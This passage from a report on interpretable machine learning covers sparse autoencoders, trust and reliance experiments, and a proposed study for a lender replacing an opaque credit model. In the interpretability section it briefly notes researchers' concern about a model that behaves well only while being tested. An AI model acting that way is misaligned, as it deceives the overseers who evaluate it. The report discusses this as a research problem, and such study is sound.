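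Michaud, Liao and colleagues automated the rest of the process in *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024). Their method, MIPS, trains a small recurrent network on a task, converts its memory into whole numbers to obtain a finite-state machine, and searches for a short formula that reproduces the machine's table, producing a Python program. MIPS solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 did not. GPT-4, writing programs directly, solved 30.

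This works because each task has a short, exact solution. A program for binary addition can replace the network completely, and anyone can check it. Continuing a news article depends on a huge number of facts and habits of language, so there may be no short program for it. Gao and colleagues raise the possibility that the circuits capable models use for complex tasks also have no simple description.

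Other researchers start with a program and use Tracr, a tool from 2023, to convert it into the weights of a transformer, so they know exactly what the network computes. They can use such networks to test methods meant to recover programs from weights, but can learn little from them about what ordinary training produces.

### Reading ordinary language models as they are

Most language model users rely on models that were not trained to be readable. The main tool for studying these models is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few patterns from a very large collection. Researchers then describe the patterns in words, as in the scoring tests discussed earlier.

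Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) review this field, known as mechanistic interpretability, in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They report that by mid-2024 sparse autoencoders could extract patterns from models with billions of parameters, so the method works on far larger models than weight-sparse training does. But they also report that some patterns never become active, some are duplicates, and retraining the autoencoder from a different random start can produce different patterns. Guide Labs cites a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders with random components did as well as fully trained ones on some standard tests. Guide Labs has a commercial interest in this criticism because it sells the alternative, but the criticism matches the concern about unstable patterns.

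Circuits built from these patterns are also hard to read. Gao and colleagues describe one method whose circuits have thousands of parts and hundreds of thousands of connections, whereas their own quotation circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. Another method has produced clearer circuits for many behaviours of commercial models, but it doesn't fully explain why attention heads select particular tokens, and every prompt needs a separate analysis.

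Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current methods can deal with the most serious failures, such as a model that behaves well only while being tested. They worry that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow. They also warn that a partial or mistaken explanation can create false confidence.

Readable models therefore can't match a frontier model's general abilities today, so anyone who needs those abilities has to rely mainly on tests of what the frontier model does. But a company that uses a language model for a narrow task, such as sorting customers' questions or flagging fraudulent emails, can try the short rule sets and concept classifiers described earlier and compare them with the language model on the company's recent messages.

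## Whether people say they trust interpretable models more

People may not use an interpretable model, even an accurate one, if they don't trust it. Many researchers assume that people trust interpretable models more, but few experiments ask people about both an interpretable model and an opaque one. Most add an explanation to an opaque model instead, so they provide only indirect evidence about the effect of replacing it.

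### Ratings of described decisions

Ashoori and Weisz (2019) made the comparison in *In AI We Trust?* using vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary situations. They recruited people through a website for paid online tasks and kept the answers of the 320 who had read carefully enough. Each person rated two ways of making a decision with AI, one for planning a customer's meals and one for setting a prison sentence.

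The descriptions also varied at random in six other ways, such as whether a person or the AI made the final decision. In the interpretable version, anyone who examined the model could understand exactly why it made a decision and which factors it used. In the black-box version, nobody could. Participants then agreed or disagreed with statements on a four-point scale:

| Rating | Black box | Interpretable | Variation explained |
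|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 2.1 | 2.4 | 7% |
| Reliability | 2.4 | 2.8 | 6% |
| Technical competence | 2.2 | 2.6 | 7% |
| Liking | 2.0 | 2.4 | 10% |

The last column is partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that interpretability accounts for after removing the effects of the other factors. By a common convention, 6% is a medium effect and 14% a large one. The gap in trustworthiness is about 0.4 standard deviations. Even the interpretable processes scored slightly below 2.5, the middle of the scale.

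People trusted AI less with prison sentences than with meals, but interpretability's effect on trust did not differ significantly between the two. From this, Ashoori and Weisz conclude that Rudin's advice to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions also applies to low-stakes ones. One participant disagreed, saying it is much worse not to know why you got life in prison than not to know why you got a taco instead of pizza.

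Ashoori and Weisz call interpretability the most important factor, but their own figures don't clearly support this. Whether a description promised information about the model's training data and test accuracy explained 10% or 11% of the variation in three of the four ratings, at least as much as interpretability did. The trustworthiness result partly reflects how trustworthiness was measured, because one of its four questions asked whether the decision maker needed more information about training and testing. But the pattern was similar for technical competence and liking, which had no such question. An organization that only wants better ratings might get them by publishing its test results and keeping the opaque model.

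### Interpretability against accuracy

The vignettes didn't say how accurate the models were. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) report seven studies of how people weigh interpretability against accuracy, with 2,475 participants from the United States and Britain. They asked how important it was for an AI system to be explainable "even if it performs accurately".

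In samples chosen to represent each country's population, the average importance rating was 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant "moderately important". Ratings depended heavily on what the system was used for. In the first study, the median was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures. People also cared more about explanations when a system allocated something in short supply, such as scarce vaccines.

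Participants rated explanations as only slightly less important for more accurate models, across accuracies from 60% to 90%. In two further studies, they had to trade accuracy against explainability by moving a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one with the opposite properties. On average they favoured accuracy, and more strongly when the stakes were high, which is also when participants had rated explanations as most important.

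These preferences were weak. Judging by the reported statistics, the average answer was about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, which means many people probably leaned towards interpretability. In the larger of the two studies, with 1,344 people, high stakes moved the average by 0.06 standard deviations.

The slider also poorly represents the choice between real models. Hardly anyone would want a model that is not at all accurate, however clear it is. In the credit comparisons described earlier, readable models were at most about 1.5 points behind, and the slider doesn't measure whether people would accept one more mistake per hundred cases for a model they could read. Nussberger and colleagues note that their definition of accuracy mentioned "mistakes", which may have made accuracy seem more important. Their definition of "explainable" also didn't distinguish a readable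 model from an opaque one with a post-hoc explanation.

Members of the public may also put accuracy first in medicine after long discussion. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision making*, a report on citizens' juries, concludes that people may value explanations less in healthcare than elsewhere, and less than professionals often assume. Jurors who favoured explanations said they could help people find and correct bias.

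### When the rules themselves lower trust

Participants in these studies read that a model was understandable but never saw one. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) showed people the actual rules of a model designed to be objectionable.

The 47 participants were law students who knew at least something about bail decisions. They first looked at 37 recorded facts about defendants and marked which ones a model should use to predict whether someone would flee or reoffend. They most wanted to exclude race and gender, and most wanted to include past jail terms and past failures to appear in court.

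Lakkaraju and Bastani then did the opposite, using the records of about 32,000 defendants to train a set of if-then rules that relied on race and gender and ignored jail terms and missed court dates. One rule classed Black men who didn't pay rent as risky. The model classified 83% of held-out cases correctly. The researchers called it a black box because most participants wouldn't see its rules, though anyone shown the rules could have read them.

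They also fitted three surrogates to the model's outputs, controlling which facts each could mention. In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the actual model or one surrogate, chosen at random. The question was whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it:

| Rules shown | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
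|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual model | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate 1 | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate 2 | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate 3 | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten people saw each version, so the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the larger gap between the versions with and without race and gender, and participants' written reasons also mostly concerned race and gender. The surrogates misled participants even though every participant had read a warning that the rules showed correlations, not causes.

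A surrogate can leave out race and still have high fidelity because other features predict race. Suppose everyone in one postcode is Black and everyone in another is white. A rule based on postcode then gives every defendant the same output as a rule based on race, so its fidelity is 100%. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that a surrogate can match a model perfectly and still hide the feature the model uses.

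The other six students could query the model through an interactive program, for instance to check how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted it.

The students who saw the actual rules had good reason to reject the model, since it treated race as evidence against people. This is the warranted distrust described at the start of the report, and it was possible only because the students could read the rules. Choosing the version with the best ratings would have meant choosing surrogate 3. If a lender replaces an opaque model with a readable one and ratings fall, it may be because people can now see a fault.

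The experiment also shows a limit to what readers notice. Surrogate 3 is a readable set of rules, so a court could use it as its model. The rules shown would then be the ones the court actually used, and law students might well approve of them. But the predictions would match the rejected model's for 98.2% of defendants. Participants mostly checked whether race and gender appeared in the rules, which doesn't reveal the effect of other facts that stand in for them. Readers therefore need to see the model's results for different groups as well as its rules.

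### Adding an explanation to an opaque model

Stated trust often rises a little when researchers add explanations without changing the model. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people rated visual displays about AI systems, with and without explanations written by a language model. The explanations raised participants' average trust from 3.76 to 4.01 on a five-point scale. Their self-rated understanding rose slightly more, from 3.61 to 3.96.

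*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* summarises a review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, who found that clear, clinically relevant explanations can raise clinicians' trust, while confusing or demanding ones can lower it or have no effect.

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) is a meta-analysis of 90 studies. The pooled correlation between explainability and trust was about 0.2, so explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. In an experiment with two equal-sized groups, that correlation corresponds to a difference in trust of about 0.4 standard deviations, similar to the difference in the vignette study.

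Results vary widely between studies. Atf and Lewis estimate that about 78% of this variation reflects real differences rather than chance. Their estimate of the spread implies that the true correlation in most settings is between 0 and 0.4, so a developer can't tell from the average whether explanations will make a noticeable difference in a particular case.

There are also problems with what the analysis combines:

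- Only 25 of the 90 studies used models that were interpretable in themselves, and Atf and Lewis give no separate result for them. The pooled figure is therefore mostly about other kinds of explanation.
- The selection rules excluded qualitative studies without statistics, but the paper describes 30 of the 90 as measuring trust through methods such as interviews and observation. It is unclear how these produced correlations.
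- Some of the pooled correlations are probably between two ratings by the same person, one of how explainable a system seems and one of how much they trust it. Someone who likes a system may rate it highly on both.
- The table and the text disagree. The table gives a correlation of 0.196 with a z-value of 17.1, and the text gives 0.194 with a z-value of 7.7. The second z-value would imply a margin of error more than twice as wide as the printed one.

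Atf and Lewis found little sign that journals had published only the positive results. They call the correlation "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others, but by their own thresholds it is weak.

### Laypeople and experts

People who know a subject can compare a model's reasons with their own. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) studied how this affects trust among 22 doctors and 22 computer science students. They looked at chest X-rays that showed either pneumonia or a collapsed lung. Each image came with an explanation of a model's prediction, consisting of a highlighted area and a fidelity score. The researchers invented both so they could combine a sensible or irrelevant area with very high or very low fidelity. Every model was supposedly 97% accurate.

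Participants then recommended or rejected each model on a scale from −2 to 2. The table shows how much the average answer rose with each change in the explanation:

| Change in the explanation | Doctors | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible area instead of irrelevant, high fidelity | 1.81 | 0.23 |
| Sensible area instead of irrelevant, low fidelity | 1.11 | 0.00 |
| High fidelity instead of low, sensible area | 0.82 | 0.32 |
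| High fidelity instead of low, irrelevant area | 0.11 | 0.09 |

Only the first two results for doctors were statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Doctors' trust depended mainly on whether the highlighted area made medical sense, even when the fidelity score showed that the explanation gave almost no information about the model.

Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople rely on fidelity instead, but the evidence is thin, because only one of the four tests of fidelity among laypeople across two tasks was significant. In the second task, students and doctors judged models that told male butterflies from female ones. The doctors had no training in telling them apart. The students had been taught how, and they behaved much as the doctors had with X-rays. A short lesson may be enough to make people judge an explanation by what they know.

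This habit is risky with a post-hoc explanation, because a sensible explanation may bear little relation to how the model works. It suits a readable model much better, because comparing the model's reasoning with one's own is one of Jacovi and colleagues' routes to warranted trust. It can still mislead experts if the model has found a real pattern they don't know about.

Laypeople have less knowledge to check an explanation against. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes a study of nearly 800 people who used an AI tool for skin conditions. A persuasive explanation made laypeople more likely to trust the AI, whether or not the AI was right. The effect was much weaker, but still present, among people with clinical training.

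Health professionals answer differently depending on how researchers ask about trust. In a Romanian survey on dentistry, *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, 87.8% of respondents said they would not trust an AI recommendation if they could not verify its reasoning. But in *Towards HCXAI*, by Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez, 41 health professionals compared several grounds for trust and ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability. People can easily agree that explanations are essential when they don't have to weigh them against anything else, as Nussberger and colleagues' participants did before they saw the slider.

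Clinicians may also be less interested in a model's technical transparency than in how to act on its output. Mingels and Penders (2026) found this among the clinicians when they reanalysed interviews with eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts. The clinicians left much of the responsibility for trust to institutions.

When Han and colleagues asked about medicine directly, 6 of 21 doctors preferred more accurate models, 3 preferred more interpretable ones and 12 said it depended. The students split almost evenly among the three answers. With so few people, the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

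### What vignettes and rating scales cannot show

A vignette describes a model as readable, but people who read a real model's rules may find them confusing or, like the law students, unacceptable. Ashoori and Weisz's result is best understood as a measure of how much people value the promise of a readable model, and it doesn't predict how they will react to a particular one.

Participants also took none of the risk that Jacovi and colleagues consider essential to trust, because the decisions they rated, such as prison sentences, were imaginary.

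The wording of questions adds to the problem. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists the questions researchers used to measure trust, and some of them suggest the answer. One is the statement "I trust the system as it provides interpretations of the results". A doctor who trusts a system because of its test record has no accurate way to respond. Other studies asked only whether people trusted the AI, so high scores in different studies may not mean the same thing.

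Trust ratings can show whether trust is warranted only if the models also vary in quality. Ashoori and Weisz's vignettes gave no accuracy figures, and all of Han and colleagues' models had the same accuracy. Other research gives reason to expect that trust won't always match quality. *Comparing Explanatory and Exploratory Explainable User Interfaces for AI-Supported Clinical Decision-Making* (Fredriksdotter, Kuratomi Hernandez and Quintero, 2026) found that one way of presenting explanations was associated with higher confidence among health professionals but not with higher accuracy. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes a similar pattern in earlier research, where explanations changed how much weight clinicians gave AI advice without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad.

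A lender can make its own survey more informative by showing loan officers the model's actual rules and a second version with a deliberate error, such as a rule that lowers the predicted risk after a missed payment. If the officers rate the faulty version just as highly, they are probably responding to the readable format rather than the content of the rules.

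## Whether people decide better with an interpretable model, and when trust is warranted

To find out whether a readable model improves a loan officer's decisions, a lender has to compare the officer's decisions with the model's outputs and with whether the borrowers later repaid. Ratings of trust don't measure whether the decisions improved.

### Measuring reliance

Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 past cases, each with two possible decisions. One group of officers sees only the model's outputs, and another also sees its internals, meaning its rules or weights.

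| | Outputs only | Outputs and internals |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs followed (of 80) | 70 | 74 |
| Wrong outputs followed (of 20) | 8 | 14 |
| All outputs followed | 78 | 88 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 12 | 6 |
| Correct decisions | 70 + 12 = 82 | 74 + 6 = 80 |

The officers who saw the model's internals relied on it more and made worse decisions. They did no better than if they had followed every output, while the other group beat the model by two cases.

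If $p$ is the model's accuracy, $a$ the share of right outputs that people follow and $w$ the share of wrong outputs that they follow, the share of correct decisions is:

$$p\,a+(1-p)(1-w)$$

Seeing the internals raised $a$ by 5 percentage points and $w$ by 30. With a model that is right 80% of the time, people therefore gain four correct decisions per hundred and lose six. If the model were right 90% of the time, the same change in behaviour would gain them 4.5 and lose them 3. A display that harms decisions with one model can therefore improve them with a more accurate one.

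*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. The gap between $a$ and $w$ is a simple measure of this ability, and it is 47.5 points for the officers who saw only outputs and 22.5 points for the others. Someone who follows all advice has a gap of zero, however good the model is.

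Researchers don't agree on when reliance is excessive. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three possible criteria, which can conflict. By one, people rely too much if they accept more outputs than the model gets right. The officers who saw the internals did so, because they accepted 88% of the outputs and only 80% were right. By another, people rely too much if they accept wrong outputs more often than right ones. These officers did not, because they accepted 70% of the wrong outputs and 92.5% of the right ones. The third compares wrong outputs that changed a correct judgement with right outputs that fixed a mistaken one, so it requires knowing what each officer would have decided alone.

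An officer who would have refused an applicant anyway has agreed with the model's advice to refuse but hasn't relied on it. To tell agreement from reliance, most of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked people for a decision before and after they saw the advice.

For numerical predictions, researchers often use the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{model's prediction}-\text{first estimate}}$$

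If an officer first puts an applicant's risk at 30%, the model predicts 50%, and she settles on 45%, the weight is 15/20, or 0.75. It would be 1.25 if she went past the model's prediction to 55%, and −0.25 if she moved away from it to 25%. The weight doesn't show whether the advice was good, so it can't replace the table above.

### The same predictions with visible or hidden weights

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 people recruited online, designed to isolate the effect of seeing a model's internals. Participants estimated what apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The model used either two of them (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or all eight, and its weights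 were either visible or hidden. The researchers built the two models to be almost equally accurate, and chose ordinary apartments for which both gave the same rounded price.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. They practised on ten apartments and learned the actual price of each. For every new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. A comparison group had no model. The table shows average results for ten ordinary apartments:

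| Model | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance between own estimate and model's | Error of own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | | | $331,000 |

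Showing people two weights made the model much easier to simulate, but people shown eight weights were worse at simulating it than people shown none. Neither display made people follow the model's predictions more closely, although participants who saw the two-feature model's weights said they were slightly more confident in them, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, than those who used the eight-feature model with its weights hidden. Having any model greatly improved participants' estimates, but copying its predictions would have improved them further.

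Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also tested whether people could correct a large error, and expected that seeing a model's weights would help. Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom, so they overpriced small apartments with many bathrooms. The last two apartments in the experiment each had one bedroom. One was real and had two bathrooms, and the other was invented and had three bathrooms in 726 square feet. On the real apartment, people without a model did better than people who had one, and those who could see the weights did worst. On the invented apartment, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who could not.

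A second experiment, with 750 people and prices at a tenth of the original level, produced the same pattern. In a third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and visible weights no longer made them worse at correcting its errors. The researchers suspected that people who saw the apartment and the weights at the same time had too much to look at and missed the unusual number of bathrooms. Guessing the model's prediction beforehand might also have drawn their estimates towards it.

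The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the guessing step and gave half the participants a message that flagged unusual apartments. The table shows the average estimates for two invented apartments, each with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced both, so lower estimates are better:

| Display | 726 square feet | 350 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| Visible weights, no message | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
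| Hidden weights, no message | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Visible weights, message | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Hidden weights, message | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning message, people who saw the weights estimated about $110,000 more than people who did not. When the message was shown, estimates did not differ significantly between the two displays. This one-sentence warning removed most of the harm, which supports the explanation that people had overlooked the bathrooms.

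The participants were laypeople who spent a short time on the task for a flat payment. An officer who uses the same rules every day may stop finding them distracting. The findings on large errors come from only three apartments, two of which had no real price. The hidden model was also linear, so the experiments measure the effect of displaying a model's internals, not of replacing a complex model with a simple one.

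### Feedback on outcomes

People can also learn about a model by seeing whether its predictions come true. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) compared this feedback with explanations in two experiments with 1,511 participants in total. Participants estimated the chance that a couple who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date, then revised the estimate after seeing the prediction of an opaque boosted-tree model, which was right about 79% of the time on new cases. Some also saw a bar chart of the features that influenced the model's predictions, either overall or for that couple. Some learned the outcome after each case, with or without a chart.

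The table shows how much each addition raised the weight of advice, in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Addition | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | 0.30 (0.16 to 0.44) | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.44) |
| Chart for the model overall | 0.15 (0.01 to 0.29) | 0.09 (−0.08 to 0.26) |
| Chart for the couple | 0.13 (0.00 to 0.27) | 0.14 (−0.03 to 0.30) |

All four estimates for the charts are positive, so the charts may have a small effect. But only one estimate is statistically significant, and Ahn and colleagues found that the effect depended on which cases they excluded. The charts had no detectable effect on the accuracy of people's final estimates. Feedback improved accuracy by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and by a non-significant 0.05 in the second.

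Feedback raised reliance more than it raised accuracy, partly because it made people's reactions more extreme. The share of estimates going past the model's prediction rose from 8% to 21%, and the share moving away from it rose from 3% to 7%. People who had followed the model and then learned that their own first guess was closer tended to trust it less on later cases, and often went against it. One bad result is weak evidence against a model that is right four times in five, so some of this loss of trust was unwarranted.

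The researchers' accuracy measure may have made some of this overshooting look harmless. They used the distance between the estimate and an outcome of 0 or 1, which rewards extreme answers. If a couple has a 70% chance of a second date, the expected error is 0.42 for an estimate of 70% but only 0.30 for an estimate of 100%.

The charts were post-hoc explanations of an opaque model, so the study doesn't show what effect a readable model would have had. It does suggest that a lender who wants officers to use a good model should show them its results.

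### Studies with professionals

Only two of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review involved people with experience of the subject or of AI. Changes that researchers tried, such as adding explanations, improved appropriate reliance in seven of the reviewed studies, harmed it in five and had no clear effect in six.

The closest thing to a workplace test of replacement is a field experiment at a large fashion company, reported in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022). Employees were given either an interpretable or an uninterpretable model to help with their decisions. They accepted the uninterpretable model's advice more often, according to a summary by MIT Sloan, where Kellogg works. The summary suggests that people who can see how a model works may believe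 they understand it, and that the uninterpretable model was harder to question.

In the apartment experiments, people who saw the weights were too slow to overrule the model on odd apartments, while the employees in the fashion study seem to have overruled it too readily. In the formula above, the first problem is a high $w$ and the second is a low $a$. Knowing whether a display raises or lowers reliance is therefore not enough to tell whether decisions will get better or worse.

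Medical studies mostly add explanations to an opaque model, and the gains are modest:

- In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, the balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists (the average of their accuracy on diseased and on healthy cases) was 79.9% with a model's predictions and 82.7% with explanations as well. With explanations, 34 of them did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.
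- *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. A model's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Highlighting the image regions behind each prediction brought it to 88.5%, a further gain that was not statistically significant.
- In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, clinicians diagnosed genetic syndromes from photographs. Explanations went with a larger rise in confidence when the model was right (0.41 against 0.30) and a larger fall when it was wrong (0.15 against 0.06). Warranted trust should look like this, but the margins of error were large.

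People may also judge a model's performance poorly. Green and Chen (2019) found that, in every condition they tested, participants using a risk assessment could not evaluate the accuracy of its predictions or their own, and did not adjust their reliance on it to its performance.

### The argument that testing is enough

If seeing a model's internals doesn't reliably improve decisions, perhaps warranted trust should rest on tests alone. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, claims that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while the ability to run a model at will is both. His argument goes as follows:

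1. A model is a tool without intentions, so trusting it means expecting it to behave in a certain way, or to keep a contract in Jacovi and colleagues' sense.
2. Whoever can run the model on any data can measure that behaviour. Running it is therefore sufficient for judging trustworthiness, and reading it is unnecessary.
3. Reading alone is not sufficient for complicated models, because nobody can work out all of their behaviour from their parts. Programmers test their code for the same reason, and Shen quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's warning about a program he had "only proved it correct, not tried it".
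4. Running the model is therefore necessary on many real problems.

Everyday practice supports his view. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how the machines work, and patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand until they have enough experience with it to feel reassured.

Doctors also rely on treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and the mechanism of lithium, a standard mood stabiliser, is still uncertain. Plausible explanations have sometimes done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing more tissue would prevent breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials refuted the theory. On this view, a doctor who chooses a less accurate model because she can read it puts her patients at risk. In *The virtues of interpretable medical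 AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) respond to the charge that this preference is a "lethal prejudice".

This criticism applies only where the interpretable model is less accurate, so it matters little for the many tabular datasets with yes-or-no outcomes on which interpretable and opaque models are about equally accurate.

The comparison with drugs also sets a higher standard than most models meet. Doctors accept a drug whose mechanism is unexplained because randomized trials compared patients who got it with patients who didn't. A held-out test only checks a model's predictions against old records. The equivalent of a drug trial would assign some doctors to work with the model and others without it, then compare how their patients fared.

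### Flaws that reading reveals

Shen's second step assumes that someone has suitable data and knows what to test. He grants that this can take enormous effort, and that reading the model requires less data, especially for finding faults. His example is an image classifier that recognised "chocolate sauce" by the spoons in the photographs. Anyone who learns this can predict that the classifier will fail on sauce without a spoon, even if the test set contains no such picture.

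In the apartment experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues needed apartments that both models would overprice by the same amount, but their records had none. They invented one after seeing that the models added $350,000 to the price for a bathroom, regardless of the apartment's size. Seeing that weight helped the researchers find a fault when they were looking for one, though it distracted participants in the middle of a task.

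Readers of an interpretable model can see a strange rule even if it affects few people, whereas a test can easily miss rare cases. If one applicant in 1,000 has a combination of features that the model handles badly, there is a 14% chance that a test set of 2,000 contains no such applicant. If it contains two and the model is wrong about both, the errors lower its accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, which nobody is likely to notice.

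Testing also failed to reveal the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data. Defenders of opaque models reply that the model was correct about who died under normal care, and that the mistake was using it to decide whom to admit. They recommend approving a model only for the exact decision it has been tested on. That is good advice, but testing an admission rule would have meant sending some asthma patients home.

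Reading a model isn't enough to show that it's accurate either. A loan officer who can read a four-line rule list can also run it by hand, but she still needs records of what borrowers did to know whether its predictions are right. A model made up entirely of sensible rules can still predict badly. Trust in a model's accuracy therefore requires test results, and reading is most useful for finding reasons to withhold trust that the tests missed.

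### What the affected person can check

The person with the most at stake usually can't run the model. A loan applicant doesn't have the lender's software or records, so she doesn't meet Shen's condition for judging the model. He treats this as a separate problem, in which she has to trust the lender as well as the tool, and recommends giving people clear evidence about how the model behaves.

Evidence about a model's average behaviour leaves some of an applicant's questions open. Suppose the lender's records wrongly show that she missed a payment. A report that the model is right for 80% of applicants doesn't help her find the mistake. If the lender tells her that rule 3 applied because of last month's payment, she can check her bank statement and ask the lender to reconsider. The lender could also correct the record and rerun an opaque model, but she wouldn't know which of the 23 entries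 to question. Shen accepts that explanations are essential where the law requires them, as it does when American lenders refuse credit.

The strength of this reason depends on how much the model decides. Blackman's review of the medical debate finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against every medical AI tool that lacks explanations. When a doctor makes the decision, she can give her own reasons for it, but this protects the patient only if she has reasons beyond the model's output. A doctor who follows nearly all of the model's recommendations may not have any.

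### A trust study for a team replacing a model

A lender that has found an accurate readable model can test its effect on decisions before switching. The study needs four groups, with officers assigned at random:

| Group | Model | What officers see |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | None | The application |
| Opaque | Current model | The application and the output |
| Readable, hidden | New model | The application and the output |
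| Readable, visible | New model | The application, the output and the rules |

Comparing the opaque group with the readable, hidden group measures the effect of changing the model. Comparing the two readable groups measures the effect of seeing the rules, which is what the apartment experiments tested. The study could run as follows:

1. Recruit the officers who will use the model, and choose past applications with known outcomes that played no part in training. Keep the model's normal error rate, because officers who meet unusually many errors have good reason to rely on it less.
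2. Ask every officer for a decision on each application before showing her the output, then for a final decision. Asking first can itself prevent mistakes, as the third apartment experiment suggests. If officers won't work this way in practice, have some of them see everything at once and compare their final decisions.
3. Give half of each aided group a worse version of its model. In the readable model, reverse the rule about missed payments. Change the opaque model's outputs so that it makes equally many errors. Don't tell officers which version they have until the study is over.
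4. Decide whether to reveal outcomes after each case, and do the same in every group. Real defaults take months to appear, so immediate feedback would make the officers better informed than they will be at work.
5. Near the end, add a few unusual applications that the model gets wrong, some with a warning and some without. Analyse them separately.
6. Record how often officers follow right and wrong outputs, how many final decisions are correct, what the mistakes would cost and how long each decision takes. Ask about trust as well, but don't count a higher rating as a success.

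The worse versions test whether trust is warranted, meaning here that officers follow the faulty model less often than the sound one. Officers who can see the reversed rule may notice it on the first case, while the others can learn of the fault only from strange outputs or bad outcomes. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* used a similar check for post-hoc explanations. The researchers shuffled the reasons attached to insulin doses, had experts remove any plausible ones, and showed the rest to clinicians without saying they were faulty. A readable model's rules produce its output, so the test has to put the fault in the model itself.

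The lender also has to choose which result the study should be large enough to detect. In the example at the start of this section, the groups made 82% and 80% correct decisions. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 6,000 independent decisions per group. The same officers followed 40% and 70% of wrong outputs. Detecting that difference would take only about 40 wrong outputs per group, or 200 applications at the model's normal error rate. Both studies would need to be larger in practice, because decisions by one officer resemble each other. A small study can therefore show that visible rules make officers miss more errors, but not whether the rules improve their decisions overall.

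Language models cannot simply replace the officers. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) used them in place of people in an earlier experiment on reliance, but on one of its two tasks, sorting biographies, they were so accurate without advice that they had little need for it.

A lender can still replace an opaque model with a readable one even if its officers decide best with the rules hidden. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's internals until the user asks for them, and warning users about unusual cases. Auditors could then read every rule in advance, and a refused applicant could see the rule that applied to her.
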